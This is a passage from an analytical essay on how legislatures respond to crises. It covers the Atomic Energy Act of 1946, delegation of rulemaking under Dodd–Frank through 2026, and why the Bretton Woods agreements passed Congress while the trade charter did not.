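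Groves still opposed the bill. According to Atomic Archive, he objected to its weak security provisions, the small military role and civilian custody of the weapons. He also thought more eminent people would serve if the work was part-time. Vandenberg's compromise amendment kept officers off the commission but created a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy Departments.

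The compromise let the services appeal the commission's decisions but not vote on them. If the commission planned to allocate less plutonium to weapons research than the services wanted, for example, it had to consult the liaison committee first. If the committee still thought the decision harmed the services' responsibilities, it could refer the matter to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either secretary could then take it to the president, whose decision was final. This arrangement resembled Harrison's suggestion of July 1945, and it satisfied enough senators for the Senate to pass the bill on 1 June by voice vote, without dissent.

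The House was harder to persuade. On 20 July it passed, by 265 votes to 79, its own version of the bill, which put a military representative on the commission. TIME reported that senators led by Vandenberg refused to accept the military representative in the conference to reconcile the two texts, and that the House gave way. The two sides also disagreed about patents, and Senator Eugene Millikin defended the Senate's more restrictive clauses for ninety minutes. The conference removed most of the House's substantive amendments. Both houses agreed to the result on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

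Congress was under moderate time pressure. Truman had called for a law "with utmost speed", but there was no fixed deadline, and the army kept running the plants and laboratories under an interim strategy that the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* describes as "hold the line". The one attempt to rush a bill through had helped to defeat it. The Act therefore belongs to the aftermath of the shock and provides little evidence of what a legislature can do in the acute phase.

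The bombings clearly put atomic energy on the agenda, since Congress could not openly debate the programme while it was secret. For the same reason, no earlier bill had failed in Congress, so there is none to compare with the Act.

### What the Act contained

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* had 21 sections. It created the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. After the first two years, members served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. A general manager ran the organisation under the commission's direction, and nine civilians advised the commission on scientific questions. The director of its military division had to be a member of the armed forces.

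The commission owned all fissionable material in the United States, even plutonium that a private laboratory made with its own money. The laboratory would receive compensation and might be allowed to keep the plutonium on its premises. The commission also owned every plant that could make such material, except research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress treated uranium and thorium ore less strictly. A mining company could own the ore it dug up but needed a licence to sell it, unless the quantity was too small to matter.

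The patent rules followed the same division between military and civilian uses. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation. Inventors had to report such inventions to the commission, normally within sixty days. For inventions with civilian uses, the commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest", which opened it to every firm the commission had licensed to work in the field. The firms paid the owner a royalty, which the commission set if the parties could not agree.

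The secrecy rules covered all "restricted data", which Congress defined as data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the commission decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers later called this doctrine "born secret". A person who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

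The scientists had protested against prison terms in the May–Johnson bill, but the law that replaced it allowed execution. The President and the Bomb, in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, judges that late changes thwarted some of the scientists' aims but that the framework of civilian control survived. This is more persuasive than the National WWII Museum's conclusion that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed. The law's text gives that conclusion only limited support, although it does tell the commission to encourage the exchange of scientific information.

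Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all bills on atomic energy went to it. Vandenberg had failed to get a joint committee set up to write the law, but this one oversaw it until 1977.

### What Congress left open

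Congress defined precisely who owned what and who made decisions, but left most technical and commercial questions to the commission. The commission could add new substances to the list of fissionable materials, set safety standards, decide who received material for research, and choose what information to release. At least once a year, the president had to approve the amount of fissionable material to be produced and the making of any bombs.

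Congress acknowledged in the act's first section that nobody could yet know how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that "any legislation will necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". The act therefore required the commission to report to Congress every January and July and recommend any further legislation it thought necessary. If an industrial use became practical, the commission had to send the president a report on its likely social, economic and international effects, and he had to pass the report to Congress with his recommendations. The commission could not license that use until Congress had been in session for ninety days after receiving the report, which gave legislators time to pass a new law.

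To address the State Department's worry about foreign negotiations, another clause provided that any later treaty approved by the Senate, or agreement approved by Congress, would override the Act where the two conflicted. Congress could therefore legislate while the United Nations was still discussing the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control.

The Act's open wording sometimes let practice change completely without Congress rewriting the text. One clause let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "from time to time". Under Truman the commission kept almost the entire stockpile, but The President and the Bomb recounts that the military obtained nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward. Civilian custody, which had been one of Groves's main objections to the bill, therefore depended on who was president.

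### What survived of the first draft

The War Department's May–Johnson bill failed, but much of its structure reappeared in the Act. Both texts put a commission in charge of research, production and regulation, gave it power to take property and control security, and protected its members from easy dismissal. Both also gave the commission technical advisers and an executive to run it. Bush and Conant had testified for the bill, but in private they had argued for an all-civilian commission, which Congress created.

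It is hard to tell how much of this McMahon's committee borrowed. The Manhattan Project was already a government monopoly, and anyone drafting a law to take it over might have proposed a similar body. The early draft's clearer contribution was to give critics specific clauses to object to, because it reached Congress as a full bill eight weeks after Hiroshima. McMahon's bill changed several of those clauses. Without the early draft, the Senate committee would probably have taken longer to work out which questions it had to settle.

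Kingdon's warning against starting a proposal after the window opens therefore needs some qualification. The McMahon bill's sponsors wrote it in about two months, after the shock, and it beat a proposal that officials had been preparing for more than a year. But the sponsors had the older text to work from and an interim arrangement that gave them time. Proposals that lack either advantage may fit Kingdon's warning better.

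### The break with Britain and the law of 1954

The committee rewrote the bill without knowing about two wartime agreements with Britain. The United States had promised to cooperate on atomic energy in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill had extended that promise to the postwar years at Hyde Park in 1944. The Senate had never seen the Quebec Agreement. Officials had misplaced the American copy of the Hyde Park document among Roosevelt's papers and were puzzled when the British mentioned it.

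The Act barred sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Together with the rules on restricted data, this ended the wartime partnership with Britain and Canada. The British resented it and went on to build their own bomb. In 1952 McMahon told Churchill, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." The remark may have been partly a courtesy. Senators might well have insisted on secrecy even if they had known of the promises, because the spy affair had involved a British physicist. The United States and Britain did not resume sharing nuclear research until Congress changed the law in 1958.

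At home, the Act obstructed private nuclear power. A reactor that runs on uranium makes some plutonium, which is fissionable. A private company could not own a plant that produced fissionable material, except for small-scale research, and the commission could not license a commercial activity that produced such material as a by-product. The commission had wide discretion, but it could not remove this obstacle by regulation. Secrecy also kept private industry from obtaining much of the technical information it needed, according to EBSCO's account of the 1954 revision.

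In 1953 the commission sent draft amendments to the joint committee, and Congress rewrote the law the following year. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and operate nuclear power plants under licence from the commission. The process for revising the law had worked, but it took eight years and needed the support of President Eisenhower, who wanted a civilian industry. Companies still held back because they feared liability for accidents, and in 1957 Congress passed another law to cap it.

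The secrecy rules lasted longer. In 1979 the government used the doctrine that nuclear weapons information is "born secret" to obtain a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer had compiled the article from public sources.

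## Delegation to agencies: the Dodd–Frank Act

The Atomic Energy Act left most technical questions to one new commission. Congress delegated far more in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to write several hundred regulations. Delegation lets legislators vote for a change before anyone has worked out how to implement it. This probably helped Dodd–Frank pass, but the disputes legislators postponed continued for years in the agencies and the courts.

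### From Lehman Brothers to the president's signature

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Congress passed an emergency rescue of the banks within weeks, but the lasting reform took 22 months. Barack Obama became president in January 2009 with large Democratic majorities in both houses, and his Treasury published a plan for reform that June. The House passed its bill on 11 December 2009 with no Republican votes, and the Senate passed a different version on 20 May 2010. After a conference to reconcile the two, the House approved the final text on 30 June by 237 votes to 192, and the Senate on 15 July by 60 to 39. Obama signed it on 21 July.

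Only three Republicans in each house voted for the final text of Dodd–Frank. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano 2014) contrasts this with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the Senate approved unanimously. Dodd–Frank's sponsors had exactly the 60 votes the Senate needs to end debate on a bill.

Congress set up a commission in May 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis, but as Wall (2015), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, points out, Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act six months before the commission reported. According to an inside account that Romano cites, Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee in charge of the bill, called the inquiry a "distraction" and accepted it only once he was sure that it would finish too late to affect the legislation.

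Wall explains that supporters of reform hurry even after a crisis because the firms that oppose new rules regain political strength as public interest fades. Dodd–Frank's sponsors had no fixed deadline and faced much less time pressure than Congress did in the autumn of 2008, but an election was coming. Republicans won the House in November 2010, less than four months after the act was signed, and a bill still in conference by then would probably have died.

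### Where the main parts came from

The idea for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) came from a magazine article that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, wrote in the summer of 2007. She proposed a commission to oversee financial products, modelled on the federal agency that protects people from dangerous household goods. She wrote that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could take out a mortgage with the same chance of putting them on the street. The Bush administration's Treasury proposed a similar body in March 2008, in a plan to make American capital markets more competitive. Warren and a colleague, Oren Bar-Gill, then developed the idea in an article of about a hundred pages, which the Obama administration named as its source. Romano notes that most of the article concerned credit cards, which played no part in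 the crisis, and only a page or so concerned mortgages.

The idea of a consumer finance agency predated the crisis, but its design was still unsettled. Bar-Gill and Warren left open whether it should be independent or part of an existing agency. The administration wanted a director and a board, while the House preferred a five-member bipartisan commission. In the Senate, Bob Corker and other Republicans suggested a bureau inside the Federal Reserve under a single director, and the Democrats accepted this. Almost all the Republicans still voted against the bill, and Corker later said the bureau was the issue that had put them off. The final bureau took over work from seven agencies. It could receive funding from the Federal Reserve of up to 12 per cent of the Reserve's operating expenses, and the president could dismiss its director only for cause.

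The power to wind up a failing financial firm had a longer history. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had closed failed banks since the 1930s and made their shareholders and creditors bear the first losses, but it had no such power over investment banks. In March 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke approached Frank about creating such a power, but nothing came of it. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, campaigned for the power from the spring of 2009, and Dodd–Frank included it.

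Much the same proposal failed before Lehman collapsed and passed afterwards, which is good evidence that the shock mattered. The comparison is imperfect, because the country also elected a new president in between. But Wall gives further evidence that reform was hard in ordinary times, noting that four official bodies recommended reorganising the financial regulators between 1949 and 1975, without result.

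Bair also wanted a council of regulators to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. Timothy Geithner, Obama's Treasury secretary, thought a council would leave nobody accountable and compared it to convening a committee to put out a fire. He lost, and the Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council.

The rules on derivatives also adapted an old device, the clearing house. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Before the crisis, firms traded many of these contracts privately, and if one side failed, the other might never collect its money. Dodd–Frank required firms to send standard contracts through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides, takes collateral from both and pays if one defaults. Futures exchanges had used clearing houses for decades, but the duty to use them for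 private contracts was new. It reversed the policy of 2000, when Congress had exempted most such contracts from regulation. The act left regulators to decide which contracts were standard enough.

The Volcker rule, a late addition to the package, banned banks with insured deposits from trading for their own profit. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had wanted such a ban, but the Treasury's plan of June 2009 did not include it, and Obama adopted it only in January 2010. The rule recalled the Glass–Steagall Act's separation of commercial from investment banking, but it targeted banks' trading for their own profit rather than investment banking as a whole.

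Smaller provisions came from bills that had stalled. Romano lists bills from 2009 and 2010 on minerals from conflict zones, oil and mining companies' payments to foreign governments, and the ratio of a chief executive's pay to the median employee's. Senator Robert Menendez had found no cosponsors for his pay-ratio bill, but Dodd–Frank's drafters included the provision to secure his vote. Adding it made the bill longer but easier to pass, contrary to what the simplicity claim predicts.

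### The Volcker rule, from statute to regulation

The Volcker rule shows how delegation works. In the statute, Congress banned banks from proprietary trading, meaning trading for their own profit instead of serving customers, and restricted their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. The ban does not cover large financial firms that are not banks, but regulators had to make them hold more capital against the same activities.

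Congress made exceptions to its ban on banks trading for themselves, including one for market making. A market maker buys securities from customers who want to sell and keeps a stock to sell to customers who want to buy. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of corporate bonds from a pension fund on Monday and still holds them on Friday. This is legal market making if the bank expects other customers to want the bonds soon, but illegal trading for itself if it is waiting for the price to rise. The purchase looks identical in both cases, and the bank may have both motives.

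The statute let banks hold securities in line with the "reasonably expected near term demands" of customers. Regulators had to decide how a bank should estimate that demand and what records would prove it. They also had to decide which holdings belonged to the "trading account" that the ban covered, and a bank's whole business model could depend on these decisions.

The new oversight council had six months to study the question, and the agencies then had nine months to adopt a regulation. Lobbying began before they had proposed anything. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor whose findings Romano summarises, examined the agencies' contacts at this stage and found that the great majority were with the financial industry. Members of the public sent most of the written comments, but these were form letters organised by campaign groups. The industry sent far fewer letters, which dealt with technical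 points in detail. Volcker and the senators who had sponsored the ban also made their case to the agencies.

Five agencies had to agree on the text of the Volcker Rule. They published a proposal in October 2011 and adopted the final rule on 10 December 2013, about two years late and 41 months after the Act was signed. Congress had taken 13 months to get from the Treasury's plan to the entire statute.

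The result ran to more than 900 pages. According to Wall, the law firm Davis Polk produced a 16-page flow chart as a simplified overview, then added seven pages on how to comply. The agencies had overlooked that the rule would force many small and medium-sized banks to write down certain bundled securities they held and risk falling below their capital requirements. Within a month, the agencies issued an exception. Congress exempted most small banks in 2018, and the agencies simplified the trading rules in 2019 and loosened the limits on funds in 2020, but the ban remained.

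Delegation was only one cause of the delay. Britain faced the same problem and rejected a ban of this kind. It instead required banks to put their retail business into a separate company, partly because regulators can check which company holds a business more easily than they can check a trader's motives. American regulators could not make that choice, because Congress had written the hard distinction into the statute and delegated the work of applying it to them. Geithner, who had helped pass the law, later wrote that proprietary trading had "played no meaningful role in the crisis".

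### How many rules the agencies finished

Other rules were late too. Romano, using Davis Polk's count, says the Act required 398 rules. By July 2014, four years after the signing, the agencies had finished 52 per cent of them (about 207) and had not yet proposed another 24 per cent (about 96). The remaining quarter had been proposed but not adopted. The deadlines that the Act set for 280 rules had all passed, and the agencies had missed 45 per cent of them (126). By July 2016, according to the progress report that McLaughlin and colleagues cite, the agencies had finished 274 of 390 rules, or 70 per cent.

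Romano gives several reasons for the slow pace. Affected firms lobbied hard, many rules needed several agencies to agree, and there were too many rules. The provisions that had little to do with the crisis added to the delay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had to write the rules on conflict minerals and executive pay while its rules on derivatives waited. It approved the minerals rule by three votes to two, a year late, after industry had estimated that compliance would cost $9 billion to $16 billion.

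These counts are a rough guide to how well delegation worked, because they give a minor disclosure form the same weight as the Volcker rule. Congress also often sets deadlines that agencies cannot meet. In a footnote to her earlier essay, Romano mentions a theory that Congress does this deliberately, because a missed deadline or a hurried rule gives constituents grounds to sue the agency and so some influence over the rule.

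### Why legislators delegate

One explanation for delegation is that it is a sensible response to a crisis that nobody yet understands, because agencies can gather information that legislators lack. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignores significant ones. Firms and specialists can therefore point out mistakes that Congress had no time to find.

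A less flattering explanation is that legislators want to avoid blame. They can satisfy the demand to do something by passing a law that requires an agency to act. They can then take the credit if the policy works, or criticise the agency and help constituents who complain about it if the policy fails.

Romano finds the desire to avoid blame a more convincing explanation in the case of Dodd–Frank, because Congress gave the agencies a year or two to write hundreds of rules, far more than they could write carefully in that time. They had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary. She also points to an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate their own candidates for company boards. Dodd–Frank expressly authorised the rule, and the SEC had worked on it for well over a decade, but a court struck it down in 2011 because the SEC had not properly analysed the costs and benefits.

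This is strong evidence that Congress planned badly, but weaker evidence of its motives. Legislators who sincerely wanted better information could also have underestimated the work. The Act ordered dozens of studies, which suggests that Congress cared about information. Some sponsors also associated themselves closely with the results. In January 2011 Menendez wrote to the SEC urging it to finish the pay-ratio rule within the year, and said that he had written the provision himself. A legislator who feared blame would have kept quieter. But sponsors have the most credit to claim, and other members may have been more concerned with avoiding blame.

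Wall's explanation seems to fit the case best. When legislators have little time to think through the details, they leave them to regulators. They also know that financial laws are hard to amend, so they give regulators broad powers to adjust the rules when markets respond in unexpected ways. The Atomic Energy Act illustrates the danger of writing fixed rules into law, since only a new law could lift its restrictions on private reactors.

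### Romano's iron law and the replies to it

Romano treats delegation as part of a larger theory she calls the iron law of financial regulation. Congress passes major financial laws in response to crises, when little is known about what went wrong. Legislators under pressure to act adopt ready-made proposals from policy entrepreneurs with access to Congress, and leave the rest to agencies. The resulting laws fit the problem badly, and checks and balances make them hard to repeal. She proposes that such laws expire after a set period unless Congress, advised by a panel of independent experts, renews them.

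If this is right, haste makes laws longer, because ready-made proposals and delegation both save time and let a legislature fit more into a bill. Wall describes a similar effect when Congress does not know which remedy would work. A simple law would require Congress to choose, but it may instead adopt a wide variety of measures in the hope that the best ones are among them.

Other legal scholars have compared seven financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief law of March 2020, and disagree with Romano on two points. They reject the "crisis-legislation hypothesis", a term one of them coined with Michael Ohlrogge for the idea that crises are the only important trigger for such laws. They also find that Congress rarely adopts a policy entrepreneur's proposal unchanged.

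The 1999 law that let banks, insurers and securities firms combine is their best example of a law triggered by something other than a financial crisis. Congress had tried and failed for two decades to pass such a law. In April 1998 the bank Citicorp and the insurer Travelers announced a merger that would break the existing rules unless Congress changed them within two to five years. The merged company lobbied hard, and Congress passed the law before the deadline.

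The proposal behind the Federal Reserve Act changed before it became law. After the banking panic of 1907, Senator Nelson Aldrich led a commission that studied central banks around the world and proposed an association controlled by bankers. The Democrats campaigned against his plan in 1912 and won. They used much of the plan's technical work, but President Woodrow Wilson added a supervisory board under government control.

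These cases refute the word "invariably" in Romano's theory but weaken the rest of it less. The 1989 law that closed hundreds of insolvent savings institutions fits neither side's account well. It dealt with a financial crisis, but Congress had let that crisis grow for most of a decade before a new president took it up. Congress then passed his draft with few changes. Because all seven laws in the comparison passed, it cannot show how often prepared proposals fail.

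Romano and her critics disagree less about Dodd–Frank than they seem to. Romano calls the consumer bureau ready-made because Warren had proposed it before the crisis. Her critics stress that bargaining in Congress produced its structure, but Romano describes that bargaining too. Warren's proposal was simple enough to explain by comparison with toaster safety rules, and the complicated parts came later. This offers some support for the weaker claim that a proposal needs a simple message, but not for the claim that its text must be simple.

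### Whether delegation only moved the conflict

Delegation probably made Dodd–Frank easier to pass. A senator could vote to ban proprietary trading without deciding what a bank could do with $50 million of bonds. Congress would have had to write something like the 900-page rule to settle such questions in the bill, and each answer might have lost a vote the sponsors needed. Senator Olympia Snowe, one of the three Republicans who voted for the final text, had worried that the consumer agency might harm Maine's lobstermen and innkeepers, who relied on loans with low payments in the off-season. A bill that fixed the terms of consumer loans would have had to deal with many such cases.

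After the Act passed, the debate moved to the agencies. For example, the Act required firms that package mortgages into securities to keep 5 per cent of the risk unless the mortgages met a standard that regulators would define. In 2011 the regulators proposed requiring borrowers to make a 20 per cent down payment, among other conditions. Members of Congress, the housing industry and consumer groups all lobbied for a looser standard, and the final rule, issued in October 2014 under the same statutory text, required no down payment. A firm that packaged $100 million of mortgages with 10 per cent down payments, all of which met the other conditions, would have had to keep $5 million of the risk under the proposal but none under the final rule.

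Some disputes over Dodd–Frank rules continued in the courts and in Congress. In 2010, the act directed the SEC to make oil and mining companies disclose their payments to foreign governments. The SEC adopted a rule in 2012, but a court struck it down in 2013. The SEC adopted a second version in 2016, which Congress cancelled in 2017. It did not adopt a lasting rule until December 2020, on its third attempt.

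Delegation moved the conflict to the agencies, but the law's supporters had also changed its starting point. Before July 2010 the banks could hope to keep proprietary trading. Afterwards they could argue about exceptions, but removing the ban would have required a new Act of Congress. Opponents did gain time, and a setting in which few members of the public could follow the argument. Whether industry won most of these later arguments is uncertain. Krawiec did not conclude that the banks had captured the regulators, and the lobbying over mortgages came from several sides.

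Delegation alone does not get a package passed. Dodd–Frank did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed much of the mortgage market and that the government had taken over in 2008. Romano attributes the omission to the sponsors' long support for the companies. In 2014, senators from both parties proposed replacing the two companies with a new federal agency. The bill passed committee 13 to 9 but went no further. Like Dodd–Frank, it delegated a hard problem to an agency, but there had been no recent shock and the parties were divided.

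Dodd–Frank postponed so many decisions that its text was less complex in substance than its length suggests. But Congress did settle a good deal in 2010, including who would run the consumer bureau, how the government would wind up a large firm, and which agency would oversee which derivatives. The act is still a counterexample to the simplicity claim, though the postponed decisions make it a weaker one.

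### The rules and the consumer bureau in late 2026

Regulators were still rewriting Dodd–Frank's rules sixteen years after the Act became law. The consumer bureau's 2026 agenda listed 20 rulemakings, many meant to loosen existing regulations, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026). These included the rules on customers' rights to their financial data and on the reporting of loans to small businesses, both of which the Act had required. The bureau was also considering changes to its mortgage standards. A rule counted as finished in an earlier progress report may therefore be under revision again.

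The bureau had lost much of its independence by then. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will, partly because Congress had never created an agency quite like it. In 2026 the Court went further and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that protected members of independent commissions from dismissal at will, but preserved the Federal Reserve's independence, as Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports. Congress had left many of Dodd–Frank's rules to such commissions, so presidents will presumably have more influence over those rules than legislators expected in 2010.

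Dodd–Frank tells the Federal Reserve to fund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from its "combined earnings". In November 2025, government lawyers adopted the theory that the Reserve had no such earnings while it was running at a loss, and so had nothing to pay the bureau. A federal judge rejected this theory in December as a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau of money, Fortune (2025) reported. The acting director, Russell Vought, then asked the Reserve for $145 million, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

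The administration had more success in reducing what the bureau did. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of financial firms and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. Its staff had fallen by almost 40 per cent between January 2025 and July 2026, and it planned to cut its workforce by 67 per cent. The bureau said it wanted to reduce the burden on business and respect the limits of its authority. According to its own report to Congress, summarised in National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau’s Regulatory* (2026), it also ended 16 existing orders against firms and closed about 40 per cent of its investigations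 in the year to June 2026.

*Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* (Sweet, 2026) described the bureau as largely inoperable, which is fair of its enforcement work but not of its rulemaking. Congress had left the director free to decide how many firms to examine and which cases to bring. In 2014 Romano complained that the bureau used this freedom to make policy through enforcement and informal guidance, avoiding the Act's requirement to weigh costs and benefits when making rules. Later directors used the same freedom to do much less examination and enforcement.

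In July 2026 a judge put the CFPB's mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director, under an agreement between the bureau and its staff union (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). In September a Senate committee approved the president's nominee, Brian Johnson, by 13 votes to 11 (Mondaq, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB*). The full Senate had not voted when the National Law Review published *CFPB Won’t Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports* that autumn. If it does not vote by the end of the year, the nomination goes back to the president.

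## Expert consensus: why the money agreement passed and the trade charter did not

Almost every Republican in Congress voted against Dodd–Frank, and the parties kept fighting over it after it became law. By contrast, most House Republicans supported the Bretton Woods agreements, which the House of Representatives approved by 345 votes to 18 in June 1945. One explanation for the difference is expert consensus, meaning agreement among specialists and officials on the problem and the kind of solution that would work. Many of the same governments later negotiated a detailed charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO), which they signed at Havana in March 1948. The United States never ratified it, although British and American specialists had agreed during the war on principles for trade.

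### Ikenberry's argument

In *A World Economy Restored*, the political scientist Ikenberry (1992) accepted that American power explains why the postwar economy was open and not divided into closed blocs. But he thought power could not explain why the US government, whose State Department wanted free trade, ended up backing a system that protected full employment and welfare policies, or how the British and American governments overcame their internal divisions. He argued that a group of British and American economists, many of them influenced by Keynes, found terms that politicians had not seen.

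His account begins with a failure over trade. In the summer of 1941 Keynes went to Washington to negotiate the terms of lend-lease, the American programme of wartime supplies to allies. The State Department wanted Britain to promise to end imperial preference, under which Britain and the rest of its empire charged lower tariffs on one another's goods. Keynes objected that this tied the future to "an ironclad formula from the Nineteenth Century", and he called the first draft "the lunatic proposals of Mr. Hull", after the secretary of state, Cordell Hull. British officials feared that without trade controls an American slump would put Britons out of work, and Keynes left without an agreement.

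Keynes dropped his defence of bilateral bargaining that autumn, and the two treasuries turned to monetary questions instead. In July 1942 White told a British official that experts should agree among themselves before involving policymakers. He thought the major countries had the same long-term interests, so experts would not need to bargain. He was fairly hopeful of influencing the two governments but less so about Congress.

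The economists found a middle position because they had drawn similar lessons from the years between the wars. Under the gold standard, a country that imported more than it exported lost gold and had to cut spending at home until imports fell, which put people out of work. Britain's return to gold in 1925 had discredited this approach. Without any rules, the country could devalue or block imports, which raised unemployment in other countries, as the devaluations and controls of the 1930s had shown. The experts' scheme would let it borrow from the Fund while it recovered, and devalue under agreed rules if the problem lasted.

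This position then won support from people who had disagreed with one another. Planners thought it would bring Keynesian management to the world economy, while free traders thought it would expand trade. Ikenberry traced the change through the editorial pages of *The Nation* and *The New Republic* in the United States and *The Spectator* and *The Economist* in Britain. He also quoted a British dispatch of October 1942 in which John Foster Dulles, then a New York lawyer, was asked whether there was some middle course between laissez-faire and a bilateral system of trade.

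Four journals and a dispatch are weak evidence for a change in political opinion across two countries. The political scientist John Odell made a similar criticism in a comment published with a later version of the argument, Ikenberry's *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods* (1993). He wanted more proof that politicians were looking for a middle course, and more information about how much support the rival plans had. As a counterexample, he pointed to the late 1960s, when experts in several countries more or less agreed that exchange rates should be somewhat more flexible, but governments did not adopt their schemes. Odell suggested that too few of those experts worked inside governments.

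### The case for American power

Benn Steil, a historian of the conference, is among those who stress a simpler explanation, that the United States had the money and Britain needed it. Richard Gardner, whose history of the negotiations Ikenberry calls definitive, likewise saw a clash between officials representing different national interests. The terms of the deal support this view, since creditors risked only what they had paid in, as White had wanted, and countries in deficit had to do most of the adjusting. Britain, the weaker side, conceded the main point in September 1943, when it gave up unlimited liability for creditors. Lionel Robbins, one of the British economists, recalled that the rest was "a compromise between essentially friendly negotiators".

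The consensus also came partly from the choice of experts. Morgenthau disliked bankers and recruited specialists who favoured New Deal planning. John Williams, an economist who wanted to start by stabilising only the leading currencies, joined the early discussions at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy institute, but soon dropped out. Ikenberry concedes that the negotiations created this community of experts, which had not existed as an independent scientific body. Their agreement may therefore not be a separate cause, because officials had partly selected for it.

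Ikenberry named two findings that would undermine his argument. One is that political leaders already had well-developed plans and merely hired experts who shared them. His argument holds up fairly well on this test. Morgenthau did choose the general kind of institution when he asked White for a stabilisation fund, but his request was far from a worked-out plan, and Churchill's cabinet was too divided to have one.

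It is also possible that the leaders would have reached roughly the same settlement without the experts. Nobody can observe that, but it helps to ask whether Britain got anything it was too weak to demand. The historian L. S. Pressnell, who also commented on Ikenberry's paper, recounts that Keynes had instructions to protect a country's ultimate right over its own exchange rate, and succeeded. Keynes had less success in keeping Britain free to restrict the conversion of sterling into other currencies. This mixed result is what one would expect if the experts' shared views shaped the text within limits set by American money.

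### Ratification in Washington

The experts' agreement did not extend to American bankers. The American Bankers Association and its New York counterpart opposed the Fund but would accept the World Bank if it took over some of the Fund's functions. According to a contemporary summary, *The Bankers' Association Reports on Bretton Woods*, their two main arguments were that members would have something close to a right to borrow and would abuse it, and that exchange rates would be too easy to change. Burgess wrote for the association that its principal fear was "inflationary use of the fund". Williams also proposed adopting the Bank and postponing the Fund. TIME described the bankers as about halfway to an endorsement, but they wanted to break up the package.

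The public did little to help the Bretton Woods agreement at first. *Morgenthau Diaries* includes a Treasury lawyer's comment, from August 1944, on an Office of War Information report called "The Public Ignores Bretton Woods". In March 1945 the chairman of the House Banking Committee told Morgenthau that most of its members opposed the bill. Winthrop Aldrich of the Chase Bank, a harsh critic, was certain that it would fail.

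The administration had planned for this fight because it remembered how the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles. To avoid a repeat, Odell writes, Roosevelt and Morgenthau put members of Congress on the delegation to the conference, including Republican leaders of the committees that would have to approve the result. Afterwards the Treasury hired a public relations specialist and helped journalists write favourable articles and radio scripts. One article, in *Collier's*, was titled "Bretton Woods or World War III". A retailers' federation sent mailings to 1.8 million stores urging people to contact Congress. By mid-May, letters to Congress were heavily in favour. Germany surrendered that month, which may also have made the public more receptive to a plan for peace.

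The campaign relied on a simple message about an obscure text. Dormael (1978), in *The Treasury Campaigns*, quotes a *New York Herald-Tribune* complaint that the experts' language was as hard to follow as the Latin of old medical prescriptions. Morgenthau (1944), in *Closing Address by Secretary of the Treasury Henry Morgenthau*, had admitted that the details might seem "mysterious" to the public but said they concerned the "bread and butter" matters of daily life. This fits the weaker claim that a complex proposal needs a simple message.

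Complexity may even have helped the agreement pass. Keynes thought his plan benefited from being "so damn boring", since trade policy aroused much stronger opposition. Odell is doubtful, because some American interests fought the bill hard, and governments have ignored other monetary plans that were just as dull. But the bankers who fought it were a narrow group, and most other voters would have struggled to work out whether the Fund would cost them anything.

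The Treasury also compromised. The revised bill left the articles of agreement unchanged but stated how the United States interpreted the powers of the Fund and the Bank, and it created a council to coordinate American policy towards them. The committee's chairman had the House clerk read out a letter from Burgess, by then the bankers' president, calling the new bill a substantial improvement, according to the Federal Reserve staff's record, *Debate on Bretton Woods Agreements* (1945). Frederick Smith of Ohio, a determined opponent, argued that the new wording limited nothing because it let the Fund help countries through cyclical swings in their payments, and a cycle could last eight years or more.

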